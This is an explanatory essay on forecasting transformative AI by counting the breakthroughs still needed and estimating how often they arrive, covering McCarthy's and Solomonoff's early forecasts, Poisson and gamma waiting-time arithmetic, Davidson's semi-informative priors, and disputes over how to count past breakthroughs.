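# Forecasting transformative AI by counting the breakthroughs still needed

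## What it means to count breakthroughs, and where the idea came from

Counting breakthroughs is a method for forecasting when artificial intelligence will change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecaster lists the major ideas that AI still lacks, estimates how often ideas of that size have arrived before, and uses both to calculate a range of dates. People in the field, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, tend to say loosely that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, is "one or two breakthroughs away", and the method treats this kind of statement as a literal count.

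That claim alone doesn't give a date, since two breakthroughs could take two years or two centuries. It becomes a forecast only when someone adds an arrival rate, the expected number of breakthroughs per year. If three are missing and one arrives every five years on average, the expected wait is about fifteen years, compared with sixty if one arrives every twenty years.

Arguments about AGI often give either the number of breakthroughs still needed or the rate at which they arrive, but not both. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems: hierarchical planning (splitting a large goal into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, learning from little data, generalization and reliability. It gives no rate, on the ground that progress in basic science is hard to predict. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate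 AGI Timelines?* (Newman, 2025) does give a rate. In its slow-progress scenario, AI agents need further breakthroughs on the scale of the biggest recent ones, and these come only once "every few years". If "few" means three to five, the six problems would take eighteen to thirty years to solve. Neither source makes this estimate, and it depends on the big assumption that each problem needs its own breakthrough and that the breakthroughs come one after another.

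How often breakthroughs arrive can matter more to a forecast than which ones are still needed. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, another forum post, argues that AGI needs deep scientific discoveries which "could easily take many decades". In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) grants the same premise for the sake of argument but gets a much nearer date. He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted some time will probably last about as long again. Since the last idea of the required size came nine years ago, he expects the next in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. His estimate rests on a single interval, which is very thin evidence, but it does show that needing a new idea doesn't by itself mean AGI is far away.

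### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and its arrival is the event being forecast. AGI is a level of ability, so either could exist without the other. AI that is superb at research but poor at much else might transform the economy, and AGI would not transform it if nobody could afford to run it.

Writers also disagree about what AGI is. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a reference page on the history of such forecasts, traces the term's probable first use to Mark Gubrud in 1997, and definitions have multiplied since. Luke Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave one of the more exact definitions, for the related term "high-level machine intelligence". He suggested that such a machine should match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations that the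 US government lists, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He added that someone who cared mainly about jobs might ask instead for 70% of occupations at human cost. Each version could need a different number of breakthroughs, so a statement that AGI is two breakthroughs away means little without a definition of AGI.

A breakthrough here means a new idea that makes possible something that more computing power and routine refinement of existing methods would not have achieved in practice. The qualifier "in practice" is needed because, with unlimited computing power, a crude method can often match a clever one. A small improvement is a refinement of an existing method that has a modest effect on its own, though many together can have a large one.

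Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Scaling means improving AI with more compute, more data and larger models while keeping essentially the same method. Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods themselves, and researchers measure it by how much less compute a system needs to reach the same performance. A method that gets the same test score from half the compute counts as a twofold gain. This measure doesn't distinguish breakthroughs from small improvements, so a tenfold gain could come from one large idea or fifty tweaks.

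### The techniques that lists of breakthroughs name

Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, learning from human feedback in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network's outputs fit the examples. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers of units. The transformer is a neural network design that calculates how relevant each piece of a text is to the others. During training it can do this for all the pieces at once, which suits it to very large training runs. Most large language models are transformers trained to predict the next piece of text.

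Learning from human feedback trains such a predictor to answer questions helpfully. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. In chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. Reasoning models build on this with reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the lines of reasoning that led to correct answers. Mixture of experts splits a network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, so the model can grow without a proportional increase in the computation needed to run it.

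It is not obvious how many breakthroughs that makes. Researchers were already prompting models to reason step by step in 2022, but the entry that Alexander dates to 2024 better fits the arrival of reasoning models, so these could count as one idea or two. Alexander's list also omits mixture of experts, which dates from the early 1990s and could be called a breakthrough that took decades to become useful or just a good way to save money.

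### McCarthy's Einsteins and Solomonoff's milestones

Forecasts that depend on a missing idea are nearly as old as the field. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many early AI predictions, quotes a 1963 article by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon expected neural networks to produce little that was spectacular for a decade or two unless there was "a genuine break-through in our knowledge of neurophysiology". He also warned that people who extrapolate predict faster trains and overlook the aeroplane.

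The best-known remark of this kind is from John McCarthy, who helped found AI as a field in the 1950s and later led Stanford's AI laboratory. In a 1977 article, the earliest source Muehlhauser could find, McCarthy said that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and quantified them as "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. He thought it would take "five to 500 years".

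The 1977 wording of McCarthy's remark is the best sourced, but other versions circulate. Beatriz Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, adds two Maxwells and five Faradays and dates the remark to 1978. The New York Times' *John McCarthy, Pioneer in Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 84* (2011) has 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of the Manhattan Project's resources. McCarthy may well have told the joke more than once with different figures.

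It is a joke, but like a forecast it gives a count of what remains, 1.7 Einsteins, and an order of work, with ideas before engineering. McCarthy had no rate at which the Einsteins would arrive, so the range is enormous, from one about every three years if the work takes five years to one about every three centuries if it takes 500. McCarthy never narrowed the range much. In his lecture slides he gave the same answer, "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years", and answered "No" to the question of whether AI has a Moore's law, a steady doubling that one could extend.

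Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference (how to draw general conclusions from data), was more willing to guess. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) took the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting as Milestone A, the start of modern AI, and set out six more milestones with rough estimates of the time between them.

| Milestone | What it is | Solomonoff's guess at the wait |
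|---|---|---|
| B | A general theory of problem solving, creative work included | 1 to 50 years from 1985, with 2 to 25 much more likely |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps as little as 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | The same as for C |
| E | Problem-solving ability near a human's, in chosen fields | A few years after C and D |
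| F | Capacity near that of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | Many times that capacity | About 11 years after F |

If "a few" means three, adding up the gaps puts Milestone E between 1994 and 2048, and more likely between 1995 and 2023. The wait for Milestone B, the general theory, accounts for 49 of the 54 years between the earliest and latest dates. Solomonoff called it the most critical bottleneck. In Solomonoff's view, too few people were working on the theory, and the commercial success of expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow field) was drawing graduate students away.

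The paper has six future milestones, but only B is a breakthrough in the sense used here. Solomonoff expected the other abilities to follow from B with engineering and cheaper hardware, so the remaining count is roughly one. This matches McCarthy's picture, in which the Einsteins come first and the Manhattan Project follows.

The last step, from F to G, has some mathematics under it. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, with machines counted as members, $x$ the computing power that a dollar buys, and $R$ the rate of spending on AI researchers. Solomonoff set both $c$ and $x$ to 1 at the start and assumed

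$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac.$$

Spending adds researchers, and researchers make computing cheaper. Solomonoff took computing power per dollar to double every four years with a community of constant size, which fixes $A$ at $(\ln 2)/4$, or about 0.173. Together the equations give

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R.$$

Because growth depends on the square of $c$, the equations make the community infinite in about 11 years when $R$ is 0.1, and in about 4.6 years when $R$ is 1. ($R = 1$ means spending enough in a year, at the starting price, to match the entire human community.) Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, since such a result usually means that the equations have stopped holding, and he concluded only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

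Solomonoff also saw that the smooth fall in the cost of computing had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For those not yet discovered, he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". Anyone who uses an arrival rate for breakthroughs relies on the same faith that discoveries will continue.

The milestones have not been reached in order. Language models can now read almost any English text and use it, which is Milestone D, though nobody first produced the general theory of problem solving that looked like the bottleneck in 1985. Solomonoff was right that learning would be essential to Milestone D.

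By 2015 Muehlhauser was calling this style of reasoning "path-specific forecasting". A forecaster might list what current systems lack, such as hierarchical planning, long-term memory and a way to combine logical reasoning with statistical learning, and conclude that AI must be at least twenty years away. Muehlhauser used the method only to set a lower bound on when advanced AI could arrive, and had not seen anyone base the number of years on much more than gut feeling.

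### Other ways to forecast the same event

Four rival methods don't need a list of missing ideas. Forecasters can extrapolate capability trends by measuring how well AI systems do on a set of tasks each year and extending the trend to the level that would count as transformative. They can estimate how much compute the training would take, using a yardstick such as the human brain or the whole of evolution, and then ask when someone could afford it. They can reason from base rates by treating each past year of AI research as a failed trial and using the number of failures to estimate how likely the next trial is to succeed. Or they can ask experts, collecting the dates or probabilities that researchers and experienced forecasters give, whatever their reasons.

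Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed models of several of these kinds, along with a Median Group model that extrapolates from a count of past insights. The models that use only broad historical frequencies put far more probability on dates centuries away than the compute-based model did. Epoch AI interprets those distant dates as mostly representing futures in which AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs, whereas a compute-based model extrapolates from inputs that people already understand. Forecasters who count breakthroughs try to make definite claims about those futures.

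Counting breakthroughs also lets others examine the reasoning behind a forecast. Muehlhauser complained that hardly any forecasters gave enough detail for a critic to identify which number they disagreed with. He also observed in the same study that changing someone's mind about one part of their model rarely changed their overall estimate. These forecasters may have chosen numbers to fit a date they already believed, and people who count breakthroughs could easily do the same.

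### Four judgements

To get a date out of the method, a forecaster has to settle four things.

- What counts as one breakthrough. If learning from human feedback and chain of thought are only small improvements, the last entry on Alexander's list is from 2017. The same standard has to apply to the past and the future. Someone who counts past ideas generously and missing ones strictly will get a high rate and a short list, and so a date that is too early.
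- How often breakthroughs come. All six of Alexander's entries together are about fourteen years apart on average. The four since 2010 are less than five years apart.
- How many remain. McCarthy's answer was 1.7, Solomonoff's was in effect one, and the forum post's list has six.
- Whether any remain at all. The remaining count may be zero, if scaling and small improvements are enough. This no-breakthrough route needs a probability of its own, because it is not just a very short wait for an idea: the date then depends on how fast compute grows and how quickly the small improvements add up.

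## The arithmetic that turns a count and a rate into dates

People planning around transformative AI need to know both the average wait and the chance that it comes within five years or takes more than twenty. Estimating those chances requires a model of how irregularly breakthroughs arrive. The simplest is the Poisson process, in which events arrive at random, independently of one another, at a given average rate.

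### Waiting for the third breakthrough

Let $\lambda$ be the arrival rate, in breakthroughs per year, and $k$ the remaining count. Over $t$ years the expected number of breakthroughs is $\lambda t$, and the chance of getting exactly $j$ of them is $e^{-\lambda t}(\lambda t)^j/j!$. The wait for the $k$-th breakthrough, $T_k$, is over by year $t$ unless fewer than $k$ have arrived, so

$$P(T_k \le t) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda t}(\lambda t)^j}{j!}.$$

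This is the gamma distribution. Its mean is $k/\lambda$ and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is $\sqrt{k}/\lambda$.

If three more breakthroughs are needed ($k = 3$) and they arrive at an average rate of 0.2 per year ($\lambda = 0.2$), the expected number over five years is one. The chances of getting none, one and two in that time are 37%, 37% and 18%, which leaves 8% for three or more. Over ten years, the chance of three or more is 32%. The mean wait for the third breakthrough is 15 years, with a standard deviation of 8.7 years. The median is about 13.4 years, lower than the mean because a few very long waits pull the mean up. The wait has a one in ten chance of being shorter than 5.5 years and the same chance of being longer than 26.6. So even a forecaster who knew both the count and the rate exactly would need a range of about two decades to cover the middle 80% of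 outcomes.

In a Poisson process, the time already spent waiting also doesn't change the expected wait that remains. If five years pass without a breakthrough, the average wait from then on is still fifteen years.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table compares this base case with four variations. Each keeps the average count at three and the starting rate, or the average of the possible rates, at 0.2 a year.

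| Assumption | Median wait (years) | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Beyond 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three in sequence | 13.4 | 8% | 32% | 24% |
| Three at once, each at 0.2 a year | 7.9 | 25% | 65% | 5% |
| Three in sequence, rate growing 10% a year | 8.5 | 14% | 67% | Under 0.1% |
| Equal chances of 0, 1, 3 and 8 in sequence | 7.8 | 43% | 55% | 30% |
| Three in sequence, rate either 0.05 or 0.35 | 17.4 | 13% | 35% | 47% |

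When researchers can work on all three problems at once, each with a rate of 0.2 a year, breakthroughs arrive at 0.6 a year at first, then at 0.4, and at 0.2 once only one problem is left. The average waits are 1.7, 2.5 and 5 years, or about 9.2 years in total. More than half of that time is the wait for the last problem to be solved, whichever problem that turns out to be.

Whether a forecaster can claim this speed-up depends on where the 0.2 came from. If it came from counting the whole field's past breakthroughs, it already reflects people working on many problems at once, and tripling it would count that parallel work twice. The 0.2 then has to be divided among the three problems. The average wait for all three breakthroughs is fifteen years if researchers move on to the remaining problems as they solve each one, and 27.5 years if they don't.

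For a growing rate, let $\lambda$ start at 0.2 and grow continuously at 10% a year. The expected number of breakthroughs by year $t$ is then

$$\int_0^t 0.2\,e^{0.1s}\,ds = 2\left(e^{0.1t} - 1\right).$$

The odds of having at least three are even when this number reaches about 2.67, which happens after 8.5 years. Growth does much more to the late dates than to the early ones. The five-year chance rises from 8% to only 14%, but the chance of waiting more than twenty years nearly vanishes, because by then the rate would be about 1.5 a year, over seven times what it was at the start. A forecaster who assumes steady growth has therefore more or less ruled out a late date already. (More research effort might not raise the rate at all, if the problems get harder as fast as the effort grows.)

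### Not knowing how many remain

The remaining count is uncertain. If 0, 1, 3 and 8 are equally likely, the average count is still three and the average wait is still fifteen years, but the chance of transformative AI within five years rises from 8% to about 43%, and the chance that it takes more than twenty years is about 30%. The fifteen-year average is then misleading, because the most likely outcomes are a short wait and a very long one.

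Nearly all of the early probability comes from the low counts. Of the 43 percentage points, 25 come from the case where nothing is missing, 16 from the case where one idea is missing, and 2 from a count of three. A count of eight adds almost nothing. Replacing the eight with a twenty would double the average count to six and the average wait to thirty years, but the five-year chance would still be 43%. This is why the spread of the count matters more than its average. Two people who give the same chances to zero and one can agree about the next five years even if they disagree widely about how long the list of missing ideas might be.

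The formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the count:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \frac{E[k] + \mathrm{Var}(k)}{\lambda^2}.$$

The first term, $E[k]$, is the average count and accounts for the randomness of arrivals. The second, $\mathrm{Var}(k)$, measures the forecaster's uncertainty about the count. In this example they are 3 and 9.5, so about three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the count, which roughly doubles the standard deviation, to 17.7 years.

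The 43% is too high in one respect, because the calculation has transformative AI arriving immediately if no more breakthroughs are needed. If scaling and small improvements would still take more than five years to produce it, the five-year chance would be only 18%.

When the count is uncertain, time passing without transformative AI also changes the forecast. After five such years, the low counts look less likely, and the probability that the count is eight rises from 25% to 44%. The chance of transformative AI in the following five years is then 21%, half the chance for the first five.

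Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, used a mixture of this kind to model how people save when they expect transformative AI. Each month is a trial that may yield a breakthrough, and both the number needed and the chance of success are uncertain. The households in the model learn only from years passing without transformative AI. Maresca suggests that they could also learn from the breakthroughs they see. This would be more useful to a real forecaster, since a year that brings one of the needed breakthroughs is very different from a year that brings none. The model is not evidence of how many breakthroughs remain, because Maresca chose its settings to fit existing forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus.

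### Not knowing the rate

Uncertainty about $\lambda$ mainly makes late dates more likely. Suppose three breakthroughs remain and the rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35 a year, for an average of 0.2. The average wait is 60 years at the slow rate and 8.6 at the fast one, so the overall average is 34 years, more than twice the 15 years expected at a known rate of 0.2. The uncertainty raises the chance of success within five years only from 8% to 13%, but it raises the chance of waiting more than forty years from about 1% to 34%.

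The lopsidedness comes from dividing by the rate. If the average wait is fifteen years, doubling the rate shortens the wait by 7.5 years, but halving it adds fifteen. Forecasters can easily be this unsure of the rate. For example, the rate from Scott Alexander's list of landmarks roughly triples if the count starts in 2010 instead of the 1950s.

### Davidson's first-success reasoning

One can even forecast from little more than the length of the wait so far. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort and computing power had gone into AI, and that nobody had built AGI yet. He then asked what that person should believe in 2021. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

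The calculation treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and finds the probability that the first success comes by a given date. This is close to the Poisson calculation with $k = 1$ and an uncertain rate. Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats every possible value of the annual chance as equally likely. After $n$ failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a $1/(n+2)$ chance of success. With 64 failed years by 2020, the chance for the next year is 1 in 66, and the cumulative chance by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

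The rule starts from an absurd place, though. It implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower "first-trial probability", $1/N$. After $n$ failures the expected chance of success in the next trial is

$$E(p) = \frac{1}{N + n/v},$$

where $v$, the number of "virtual successes", controls how far each failure lowers the estimate. (A smaller $v$ means a bigger drop.) Davidson favoured $N = 300$, with anything from 100 to 1,000 being reasonable, and $v$ between 0.5 and 1. With $v = 1$, 64 failures lower the annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 comes out at about 4%.

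These are "semi-informative" priors, starting beliefs that use some general knowledge but nothing about how AI actually works. Davidson used that general knowledge to choose $N$. He looked at eleven ambitious goals that science and engineering had reached, with a median time of 75 years, and at notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. He considered all of these comparisons fairly weak, which matters because the choice of $N$ affects the answer more than anything else does. The long run of failures matters less, because someone who thought from the start that AGI would take centuries learns little from 64 years without it. Those years alone therefore can't justify near-certainty that AGI won't come soon.

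The formula also gives a very long tail. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 and $v = 1$, there is a 20% chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years of effort. If the annual chance of success were known to be exactly 1 in 300, that chance would be about 2%.

Besides calendar years, Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, or as a 1% increase in the most compute used to develop a single system. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute. The last two are higher because both inputs were growing fast, so each year contained more trials. He used percentage increases because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of effort needed. With fixed amounts, most of the probability would have fallen within about twenty years.

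Combining the definitions and allowing a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. These figures date from 2021 and take no account of what AI systems can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that expert forecasts have since moved from around mid-century towards the near term. The 8% was a starting point for adding other evidence and is unsuitable as a current forecast.

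### When AGI needs several tasks

In one variant, Davidson assumed that AGI requires several tasks, which could be different abilities or breakthroughs. Each task has its own first-trial probability and record of failure. Researchers can work on all the tasks at once, and the tasks are independent, so the chance of finishing them all by a given year is the product of the chances of finishing each one by then.

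Requiring several tasks instead of one makes early success much less likely. Davidson set the chance of AGI within the first hundred years at 25% in both versions. A single task then has a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, while each of three tasks has 1 in 60, so the chance that all three succeed in the first year is 1 in 216,000. The chance of AGI within the first ten years is about 3% with one task and about 0.3% with three. In the several-task version, the annual chance starts near zero, climbs for decades and then slowly declines, overtaking the single-task version after 25 to 50 years. This pattern is more believable, since AGI was surely more likely in 1970 than in 1957. Davidson also tried a version in which the tasks must be done in order, which keeps the early chances low for longer. With ten steps, the annual chance takes about fifty years to catch up with the single-task version.

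Requiring two tasks instead of one slightly raised the chance of AGI by 2036, from 4.2% to 5.4%. Because the hundred-year total is fixed, making AGI less likely in the early decades makes it more likely in later ones. The calculation also assumes nothing about how many tasks researchers had finished by 2020, so there might have been only one left.

The result depends heavily on how many breakthroughs are left. An appendix to the Open Philanthropy report considers tasks that researchers have failed to complete every year since 1956, using Laplace's generous assumption of a 50% chance of success on the first trial. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one such task remains, 4% if two remain, 0.8% if three remain and 0.03% if five remain.

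The three parallel searches in the table, each at 0.2 a year, all succeed within the same sixteen years 88% of the time, compared with that 0.8%. Both calculations assume three independent tasks, but they base the rate on different evidence. Someone who counts breakthroughs assumes that the missing ideas are about as hard to find as the ones researchers have already found. The appendix assumes that each missing idea is as hard as 64 years of failure would suggest, however many others researchers have solved in the meantime. Neither assumption seems right. People tend to solve the easier problems first, so what remains is probably harder than average, but nobody has been working on all of it since 1956. If researchers had failed at each of the three tasks for only five years, a case that Davidson mentions but didn't model, the appendix's formula would give about 38%.

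### When the Poisson assumption fails

Ideas often depend on one another. Reasoning models needed good language models, and most of those needed the transformer. When the missing ideas form such a chain, researchers can't look for them all at once, so the sequence calculation fits better. Problems can also share a source of difficulty without depending on one another. Suppose three parallel searches each have a rate that might be 0.05 or 0.35. If the rates are unrelated, the chance of finishing within five years is 14%. If all three are fast or all three are slow, the chance is 29%, because there are no longer cases where one slow search delays the result when the other two are fast. A single idea may also solve two problems on the list, which would reduce the count from three to two and raise the five-year chance in the base case from 8% to 26%.

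Ideas may also arrive in clusters, for instance when a new method opens up several problems together. Suppose they come in bursts of three, with one burst every fifteen years on average. The long-run rate is still 0.2 a year and the average wait for three ideas is still fifteen years. But compared with a Poisson process, the chance of getting all three within five years rises from 8% to 28%, and the chance of waiting more than forty years rises from about 1% to 7%.

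Each breakthrough may also raise the rate by making the next one easier to find. If each raised it by half, the three average waits would be 5, 3.3 and 2.2 years, or 10.6 in total. Unlike a rate that rises with time, this one stays the same until the first breakthrough arrives, so a slow start delays everything after it.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case in which AI does all the AI research and new ideas arrive faster as its capability grows. In this model, progress eventually accelerates without limit. If each idea improves capability by 1%, the 90% range for when this happens is 15.5 to 17.9 months. The range widens to 9.7 to 31.9 months if each idea doubles capability, and to 6.9 to 57 months if each multiplies it by ten. The paper presents these figures as illustrations, not forecasts, but they matter for anyone counting breakthroughs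 because they show that the date is much less certain when progress comes from a few large ideas than from many small ones. Li and colleagues also found that if the strength of the feedback is uncertain and might be close to zero, very long waits become likely enough to make the average wait infinite, even though the event is sure to happen eventually.

The definition of a breakthrough also affects the result. Li and colleagues point out that if one "idea" is really several stages grouped together, the wait for it no longer follows the simple random pattern. Suppose each of the three breakthroughs in the base case consists of three steps, and steps arrive at 0.6 a year. A breakthrough still takes five years on average, and all three still take fifteen. But there are now nine waits instead of three, so very short and very long ones are more likely to cancel out. The standard deviation drops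 from 8.7 years to 5, and the chance of finishing within five years drops from 8% to 0.4%.

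## Counting past breakthroughs and estimating how often they arrive

Forecasters have to estimate the arrival rate from the record of past breakthroughs. People looking back on AI research have put the rate anywhere from one to seven per decade. They mostly agree about what happened but disagree about which advances count as breakthroughs. If three more are needed, the average wait would be thirty years at the lowest rate and about four years at the highest.

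### From one a decade to seven

The phrase "every few years" comes from the slow scenario in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, but Newman also gave a more specific figure there. He counted arguably one major breakthrough in the 22 months between OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released in March 2023, and its reasoning model o3, which he dated to January 2025. That breakthrough was reinforcement learning on chains of thought that models had generated, and one in 22 months is about 0.55 a year. He thought that AGI, which he defined as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, needed several more breakthroughs. He expected that reaching it within three or four years would require at least one a year.

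Two readers disputed the slow scenario's rate in the comments. One thought that breakthroughs of this size came at least every five years or so, and asked why the remaining problems should then last beyond 2035. The other argued that if reasoning models count as a breakthrough, the previous ten years had produced seven:

- skip connections, which carry a signal past some of a network's layers and make very deep networks trainable (2015)
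- the transformer (2017)
- learning from human feedback, together with modern policy gradient methods, which adjust a model towards actions that earned a reward (about 2017)
- the scaling hypothesis, the bet that existing kinds of network would keep improving if people made them much larger (2016 to 2020)
- chain of thought (2022)
- very large mixture-of-experts models (2023 to 2024)
- reinforcement learning for reasoning (2024).

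Newman answered that he would not defend his vague use of "breakthrough" or his "handwavy" estimates of how many breakthroughs AGI needs and how often they occur. He wanted someone to attempt a more rigorous analysis, though he didn't expect it to produce a precise date.

Several of the seven may not meet the definition used here. The scaling hypothesis was a bet on using more compute with the same method, which is nearly the opposite of a breakthrough. The earlier doubts about mixture of experts, and about counting chain of thought separately from reasoning models, also apply. A strict count might therefore be four. The count could also be higher than seven, because the entry on human feedback contains two techniques and the list leaves out diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

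The lowest rate comes from Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a November 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt. It responds to Anthropic's forecast that AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields by early 2027. Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance and thought it would probably require an algorithmic breakthrough big enough to push progress well above its existing trend. He wrote that such breakthroughs come "more like every 10 years than every couple of years", at least for automating software engineering.

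People who quote the figure as one breakthrough per decade leave out that qualification. Greenblatt thought the existing trend already included some substantial advances, so even a very important idea might not count as trend-breaking. His two numbers are reasonably consistent. At 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one trend-breaking idea in the seventeen months or so after the post was about 13%, and not every such idea would have been enough.

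This unit also changes as the field grows. In a small field, one good idea can change the overall trend, but when thousands of people contribute, several good ideas tend to arrive together and average out into steady progress. Greenblatt gave this as a reason to expect fewer trend-breaking ideas over time, but noted that averaging smooths progress much less if a few ideas account for most of it. Even a large breakthrough's effect tends to be spread out while researchers work out how best to use it, so counting jumps in a performance graph will miss ideas that mattered.

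| Estimate | What counts | Breakthroughs per year | Average wait for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Ideas that push software engineering automation above its trend | 0.1 | 30 years |
| Newman's slow scenario, reading "few" as three to five | Ideas on the scale of transformers and reasoning models | 0.2 to 0.33 | 9 to 15 years |
| Newman on GPT-4 to o3 | Major breakthroughs | 0.55 | 5.5 years |
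| The reader's list of seven | Anything about as important as reasoning models | 0.7 | 4.3 years |

The four rows count different kinds of breakthrough, so the figures in the last column are not forecasts of the same thing. Three ideas that each break the trend would advance AI much further than three entries from the list of seven, so someone who adopts the lowest rate should usually assume that fewer breakthroughs are needed.

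### Splitting each breakthrough in two

In the base case, three breakthroughs arrived in the past fifteen years and three are still needed. A second forecaster counts every breakthrough, past and future, as two steps. The rate is then 0.4 steps a year, and six steps remain. The average wait is still fifteen years, as it should be, since the two forecasters disagree only about words. But the standard deviation falls from 8.7 years to 6.1, as it also did when each breakthrough had three steps.

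In general, if the forecaster splits every breakthrough into $m$ parts, then

$$\text{mean} = \frac{mk}{m\lambda} = \frac{k}{\lambda}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\sqrt{mk}}{m\lambda} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\lambda}.$$

With ten parts, the standard deviation is only 2.7 years. This extra confidence comes entirely from treating the parts as independent, not from new evidence about AI. If the second half of an idea always quickly follows the first, the true standard deviation stays close to 8.7 years. Splitting is justified only where researchers had to wait separately for each part.

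It is worse to count the past finely and the future coarsely:

| Past 15 years | Still needed | Rate per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 whole breakthroughs | 3 whole breakthroughs | 0.2 | 15 years |
| 6 half-breakthroughs | 6 half-breakthroughs | 0.4 | 15 years |
| 6 half-breakthroughs | 3 whole breakthroughs | 0.4 | 7.5 years |
| 3 whole breakthroughs | 6 half-breakthroughs | 0.2 | 30 years |

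The mistake in the third row is easy to make because past ideas have names, papers and dates, while missing ones appear as problems, such as continual learning. A problem can need several techniques. Getting computers to translate well took at least word vectors (lists of numbers that represent meanings), networks that turn one sequence into another, attention (the relevance calculation that transformers rely on) and the transformer itself. If continual learning also needs four techniques, they would take 5.7 years on average at 0.7 a year, the rate from the list of seven. At that rate, which first looked like more than one breakthrough every two years, researchers would solve only about one such problem every five or six years.

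Forecasters can avoid the mismatch by counting both past and future breakthroughs as techniques, or both as problems. Either choice requires some guesswork, because techniques are easier to count in the past and problems are easier to name in the future. Forecasters should at least write down how many techniques they assume a problem takes to solve, since that number can change the forecast date as much as the rate of breakthroughs does.

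### Which date, and who decides what was important

After settling on a unit, the forecaster still has to give each breakthrough a year. An idea's first proposal, the first version that works well, and its use at scale can be decades apart. Mixture of experts was first proposed in the early 1990s, but the list of seven puts it in 2023 to 2024, when very large models used it. The gap was shorter for the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 how much a very large one could do.

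Dating breakthroughs by proposal or by large-scale use can give the same forecast, provided the missing ideas are counted by the same rule. Suppose new ideas are proposed at a rate of 0.2 a year and each takes five years to reach large-scale use. On average, one idea is then between the two stages. If three needed ideas are not yet in large-scale use but one of them is already in the literature, two remain to be proposed. Those proposals take ten years on average, and the last idea needs another five to reach large-scale use, for a total of fifteen. Counting arrivals at large-scale use also gives fifteen years, because three ideas remain at 0.2 a year. A forecaster who mixes the rules could get ten years by waiting for two proposals and omitting the lag, or twenty by waiting for three and adding it.

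The transformer also shows how hindsight affects the list. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added an attention mechanism to a translation network in 2014, but that network still read text one word at a time. The transformer dropped this step-by-step processing and relied on attention throughout. It also used skip connections from 2015 and a way of stabilizing training from 2016. The paper that introduced it was mainly about translation. Someone compiling a list of breakthroughs at the end of 2017 could reasonably have called it a good translation system built largely from known parts.

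The transformer is now on nearly every list, usually in the same entry as attention. Whoever adds the last component tends to get credit for the breakthrough, and the earlier components are counted as precursors. The reader who listed seven breakthroughs gave skip connections a separate entry, while Alexander's six landmarks include the transformer but not skip connections, so the two lists divide the same history differently.

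Lists made in hindsight also leave out ideas that once looked important but led to little. Capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton's group published in 2017 as a better way for networks to recognize objects, attracted a great deal of interest but appear on neither list. This omission matters when forecasters use the past rate of breakthroughs to estimate how long a list of future ones will take, because the future list may include some that turn out to be unnecessary.

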